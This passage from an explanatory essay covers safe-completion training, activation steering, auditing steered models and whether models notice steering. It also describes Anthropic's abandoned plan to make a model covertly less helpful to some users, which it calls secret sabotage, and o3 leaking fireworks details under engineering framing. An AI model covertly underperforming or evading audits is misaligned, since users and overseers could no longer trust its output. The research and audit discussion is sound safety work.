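A model can also learn to give a safe version of an answer directly, without anyone changing its activations at run time. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 this way to try to fix a weakness of refusal training, which teaches a model to judge what the user intends. OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave full technical details for igniting fireworks material from a distance when the request sounded like an engineering exercise, but refused a blunter request for the same information.

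Safe-completion training teaches three kinds of response. The model answers harmless requests fully. When the subject is restricted but not forbidden, it gives general guidance without operational detail. When even partial help would be unsafe, it refuses, explains why and suggests alternatives. For the fireworks request, GPT-5 withheld the specifications, referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers. Under the policy, the model should refuse if a user states an intention to cause harm, even when the information itself would be allowed.

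During reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives a score for each answer, the reward is

r = h × s

where h measures helpfulness and s measures safety, both from 0 to 1. A dangerous answer with h = 1 and s = 0 earns nothing. A bare refusal with h = 0.2 and s = 1 earns 0.2, and a safe overview with h = 0.7 and s = 1 earns 0.7. The model therefore learns to be as helpful as it can within the safety policy, much as projection looks for the smallest change that satisfies a constraint. But the product isn't a strict limit. An answer with h = 1 and a slight violation, s = 0.8, earns 0.8 and beats the fully safe overview.

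To measure the effect of safe-completion training, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, which differ in many other ways. They tested the models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic, with four answers to each. In the controlled pair, the model with safe-completion training gave safer answers to requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and was about as safe as the other model on plainly harmless or malicious ones. In both comparisons, the failures that remained were less severe and the safe answers were substantially more helpful.

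The drop in severity matters because when a conventional classifier misses a harmful answer, the whole answer gets through. A model trained to leave out operational detail may reveal less even when it misjudges the request. The helpfulness results are harder to compare because Yuan and colleagues averaged helpfulness only over answers judged safe, so the two models' averages cover somewhat different sets of answers.

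Attempts to get a similar effect by steering have had mixed results. SafeSteer steers a model towards safe content without requiring a refusal. In tests by Wang and colleagues, it raised the share of harmful prompts that Llama-3.1-8B handled safely from 72.4% to 81.8%. But it required the category of harm in advance, and on sexual content the share fell from 88.5% to 75.5%. *ALTSTEER* (2026) is more cautious and keeps the model's refusals, steering them towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

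### What a refusal leaves behind

A user who gets a refusal can complain, rephrase the request or go elsewhere. The operator can count refusals by subject and see when a classifier is too broad. Anthropic asks users to report wrongly blocked requests through a feedback button and says these reports help it narrow its safeguards. It also credits users for part of the extra cost when a conversation switches models.

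Users still have a limited right to contest decisions. Anthropic has an appeal form for people who think it has wrongly suspended or banned their account. They must log in with that account to use the form, and the company warns that replies are slow. For a single refusal, users have a feedback button but no formal appeal.

When a correction alters an answer, the user sees no sign of it and so has nothing to report. A chemist who gets a vague reply may blame the model, the wording of the question or the difficulty of the subject. If the operator doesn't log corrections, its own staff can't identify the cause either. A log could record the layer, the token and the size of each correction, but users would see this only if the operator chose to show them.

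### Anthropic's hidden safeguard

No law seems to specifically require a company to tell users when it has steered an answer. The best-documented case of company practice is Anthropic's abandoned plan to make Fable 5 secretly less useful for developing competing language models. The original system card, quoted at length in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), disclosed that the safeguards existed but said they would "not be visible to the user". It estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If those organizations each sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguards would have affected about 30% or more of their requests.

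*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation for dropping the plan, which contains a serious argument for secrecy. Anthropic argued that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it takes time to make one robust enough. A hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, which let the company release the model quickly "with very few false positives". Anthropic nevertheless called its choice "the wrong tradeoff", apologized and said that users should be able to see its safeguards.

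Secrecy may well reduce the number of mistakes, but it also makes the rest hard to find. Nobody affected by a hidden false positive would have known to report it, so the company would have had to find its own mistakes, and outsiders couldn't have checked its claim that there were few. Suspicion also continued after the policy ended. MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic denied viral claims that it had trained Claude to sabotage users' work, while acknowledging the hidden limits of June. A user who gets a bad answer has no direct way to check such a denial.

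The plan also shows that changing a model at run time can unintentionally damage its reasoning. Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the hidden safeguards caused repeated reasoning failures in working copies of Mythos 5, along with what it calls apparent distress. Anthropic monitored for this during development and says the version it launched caused no increase. In interviews about the safeguards, the model said it preferred the visible handover that replaced them, though it still raised some concerns.

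### What an inspector can read

People who can look inside the system may find projection easier to understand than blocking. With a cap on the Assistant Axis, they can inspect the direction and the floor, and measure the correction at each token. CAM-Steer produces a separate risk score for each kind of harm, so a log could show that a correction was mainly about fraud. A text classifier's score of 0.93 doesn't show which part of the request triggered it.

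This advantage comes from using simple directions, which blocking can use too. An inspector can examine a linear probe's weights as easily as a steering vector, and a blocking system could use CAM-Steer's risk scores to decide when to refuse. Names can also be misleading. In the BarrierSteer experiments, a barrier trained only on copyright reduced harmful answers across all 14 categories by three quarters, so an inspector would have learned little about the actual problem from a log entry reading "copyright".

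### States that no prompt can produce

Many auditors can only send prompts to a model and read its answers. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved that such an auditor can't recreate a steered model's internal states by prompting an unsteered copy. The function from prompts to activations is non-surjective, meaning it doesn't reach every point in the activation space, because a model accepts only finitely many prompts and the space is continuous.

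Suppose a model's states were single numbers, and the only possible prompts produced 1, 2 and 3.5. Adding a steering vector of 0.3 would give 1.3, 2.3 and 3.8, which no prompt produces. A vector of exactly 1 would turn the first state into the second, but a vector chosen for some other purpose would almost never have the right length. In thousands of dimensions, it would also need exactly the right direction.

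The proof runs as follows.

1. For two prompts, let g be the squared distance between the steered activation on one and the ordinary activation on the other. A match means g = 0.
2. If the model uses smooth functions such as GELU, g is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, meaning that a power series describes it exactly near every point.
3. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw has no chance of hitting. Mishra and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights for which g isn't zero.
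4. Models start from random weights, and earlier work showed that a finite amount of ordinary training preserves the result.

The theorem covers the usual steering vectors, built as the difference between two average activations. It also covers a vector designed to force a match at one token, because the two sequences of activations then almost surely differ at the next token. In tests on three models, Mishra and colleagues looked for matching prompts with an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations and with prompts that contain many examples. Neither method found one.

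The result rules out only an exact match between internal states, treated as perfectly precise numbers. A prompt could still bring the model close to a steered state or make it write the same words. The proof assumes that steering adds a vector at every token. It doesn't directly cover a cap, which leaves many activations unchanged and has a kink at its floor. However, a corrected state seems just as unlikely to match a natural one.

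The theorem means that auditors can't replace tests of the steered service with tests of an unsteered copy. They need access to the system as users get it, with every correction switched on. The theorem also means that if researchers make a model misbehave by changing its activations, they haven't proved that a prompt could do the same. Mishra and colleagues warn against treating the two as equivalent.

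An auditor who has the weights and a log of the activations can detect steering directly by rerunning the model on the same text without steering and comparing the new activations with the logged ones. Any difference too large to be rounding error shows that something was changed. Someone with only a chat window cannot run this test.

### Can a model notice the change?

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) tested whether a model can report an intervention on itself. They added a vector for a concept, such as London, to the model's activations and asked it whether anything had been injected. Without special training, seven open models noticed between 0% and 8.1% of the time.

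Training changed this considerably. The team trained each model on 500 concepts and tested it on 121 others. Qwen 2.5 32B detected 95.5% of the injections and named the concept in 71.2% of cases, while Llama 3 8B detected only 43.3%. No model reported an injection when there was none, but in a further test Gemma 2 9B raised a false alarm for 6% of random vectors.

The trained models had learned to recognize a particular type of vector. Gemma usually detected vectors built for the same concepts by other methods if they pointed in similar directions to the training vectors, and almost never detected the rest. Its detection rate was also near zero for weak injections and rose above 90% once they were strong enough. A cap often makes small corrections along a direction that no such training has covered, so a model may well miss them.

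Noticing the steering didn't help the models resist it. When the team steered five models towards wrong answers to factual questions, all five gave the wrong answer more often after the detection training than before. Gemma's rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. This was partly because strong steering made the untrained models write nonsense, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer they were steered towards.

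The training also had serious side effects. Afterwards, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests even without steering, up from 1%. Gemma's GSM8K score fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Halving the strength of the added training brought the score back to 78.1%, but detection dropped to 43%. An operator who wants users to know about an intervention can tell them far more reliably by having the program that makes the change display a notice.
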